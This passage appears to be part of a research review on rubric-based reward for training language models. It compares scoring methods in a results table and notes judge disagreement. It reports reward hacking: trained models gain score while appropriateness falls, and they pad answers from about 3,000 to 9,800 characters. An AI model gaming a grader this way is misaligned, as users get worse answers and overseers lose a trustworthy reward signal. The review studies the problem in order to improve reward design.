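In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare two answers and write criteria for their differences, instead of using a fixed list. The judge scores each criterion from −2 to 2 according to which answer is better, and a formula averages the scores. Separate checks enforce firm requirements such as word limits. Comparing answers could expose an unforeseen fault, such as advice to spend the same money twice, if only one answer has it. The researchers report steady gains from training with this system instead of a conventional reward model.

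### Adding an overall judgement

The checklist study dealt with the useless overviews by requiring, in every list, that the answer address the request directly, in a suitable tone, and without excess or off-topic material. This requirement had the maximum weight of 100. It is close to an overall judgement, though a model can still offset a low score on it by scoring well on enough other items.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best test of whether the judge should consider criteria together. The table compares Qwen3-4B before training with versions trained on the same medical criteria, scored in different ways:

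| Scoring method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in which an answer must meet every criterion | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score, with the whole list in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Using one overall score, with the criteria worded the same, recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness and gave better coverage than the weighted sum. It did about as well as the researchers' more elaborate method, shown in the bottom row.

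Grouping helps because an extra point is worth little unless the rest of its group is right. If the criteria are independent and $p_j$ is the probability of meeting criterion $j$, then raising the probability of meeting criterion $i$ in group $G$ increases the expected reward in proportion to

$$\prod_{j \in G,\; j \ne i} p_j.$$

In a group of four, the chance that the model meets all three of the other criteria is 0.73 if it meets each one 90% of the time, and 0.13 if it meets each one half the time. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the score whatever else the answer gets wrong. But the group scores are still added together, so the model can gain by writing more. The version in the bottom row wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 before training.

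None of the scoring methods in the table brought appropriateness back to its level before training. In science, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The researchers think a long list of substantial requirements is too much for a judge to assess at once.

An overall judgement can also be kept out of the reward and used to check it, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges with and without the rubric. But judges without criteria can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers from before and after training on the weighted sum. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the answers from before training in 90.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1.2%.
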